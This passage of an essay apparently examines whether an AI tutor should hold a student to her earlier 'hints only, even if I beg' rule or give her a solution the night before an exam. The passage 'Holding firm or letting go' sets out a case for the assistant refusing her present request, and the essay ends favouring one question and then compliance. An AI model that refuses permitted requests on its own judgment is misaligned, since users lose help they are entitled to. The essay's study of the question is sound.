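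Most of the possible mistakes are easy to correct on a Monday. Hana can't unread the solution to this problem, but she has plenty of others to practice on, and if the assistant wrongly makes her wait, she still has three days to catch up. On Thursday night, making her wait until morning would amount to a refusal, because she would get the solution just before the exam, when it would be almost useless.

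Whether the assistant may refuse Hana or make her wait also depends on what she authorized. Soft paternalists allow a brief inquiry without permission, but an eight-hour wait over homework is too long to count as one. If Hana had written "after eleven, make me wait until breakfast", the assistant would have clear authority to do so, provided it knew the time and still had her instruction. But she wrote "even if I beg", which, like the smoker's instruction to her friend, may be a waiver or just emphasis.

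### Holding firm or letting go

The case for refusing Hana is stronger than the low stakes suggest. She predicted this situation and told the assistant what to do in it. The smoker's friend can refuse only by keeping the smoker's property, whereas the assistant only has to decline to write a page of mechanics. Hana can still consult a textbook, a classmate or another assistant, and the rule ends on Friday anyway. If the assistant gives in as soon as she pleads, her instruction has achieved almost nothing. Feinberg would let the assistant refuse if she knowingly gave up the right to be released.

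Someone who favors immediate release could answer that Hana wrote her rule three weeks before the exam, when she was on schedule. She knows more now than she did then, including how much the hints have been helping, and the assistant knows little except what she tells it. On the common view of promises, she can release the assistant, because being tired doesn't make her incompetent to choose how to study.

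Another reason goes beyond her case. If developers train a model to refuse clear instructions for the user's own good, they have to trust it to distinguish what the user authorized from what it has guessed about her. A model that gets this wrong could override millions of people, most of whom never asked to be held to a commitment. A model that states its concern and then does as the user asks is easier to predict and correct. I find this argument persuasive as a default for users who have made no arrangement. I find it less persuasive when the user wrote an arrangement herself, because the model can check her words instead of guessing.

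The company's interests complicate both arguments. Hana is more likely to keep paying for an assistant that pleases her tonight, which gives the company a reason to favor releasing her from the commitment. But hints take many more messages than a solution, so a company that wanted to increase usage might prefer to give her hints. OpenAI says it intends to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them, but acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its published rules. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. An outsider can't tell from either statement whether a particular reply served Hana or the company.

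Better measurements would help. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimized for well-being, proposes measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress toward goals, instead of user satisfaction at the end of each exchange. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a study in which participants ranked six pieces of advice twice, once by what the person asking would most want right now and once by what would help more in the longer run. The second ranking was still a prediction, so a company could measure the longer-run benefit more directly by asking students after their exams whether they were glad the assistant had given way or held out.

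It seems best for the assistant to ask Hana one question and then release her from the commitment. It could remind her that she asked for hints only until Friday and ask what has changed. It could also offer to solve a similar problem in full, so that she has a worked example and can still try this one herself. If she says the hints are teaching her nothing and she needs to see the method once, she has a good reason and should get the solution. If she says nothing has changed and she is just tired, she is probably lapsing. The assistant can tell her so and suggest going to bed, but if she asks again it should give her the solution, because a mistake would do little harm and her instruction was ambiguous. *Position* recommends a similar division of authority, in which the user chooses the model's role and the model may disagree if it gives reasons, but the user can overrule it.

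The assistant could have avoided most of the difficulty by asking Hana, when she set the rule three weeks earlier, what it should do if she begged. She could have answered in a minute. She might have chosen a reminder, a wait until breakfast or a flat refusal at night, and the assistant could then justifiably have held her to that choice. Even if she chose a flat refusal, she should have a way to cancel the rule that she is unlikely to use during a lapse. For example, if she returned on Tuesday afternoon, rested, and explained that she had found a better way to study, the assistant should release her, because it would have no reason to doubt that she meant it.

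Giving her the solution at midnight also doesn't have to end the rule. Unless she says she no longer wants hints at all, the assistant should go back to giving hints on the next problem. If she then asks for a second and a third solution, it should ask once whether she wants to drop the rule, and then accept her answer.
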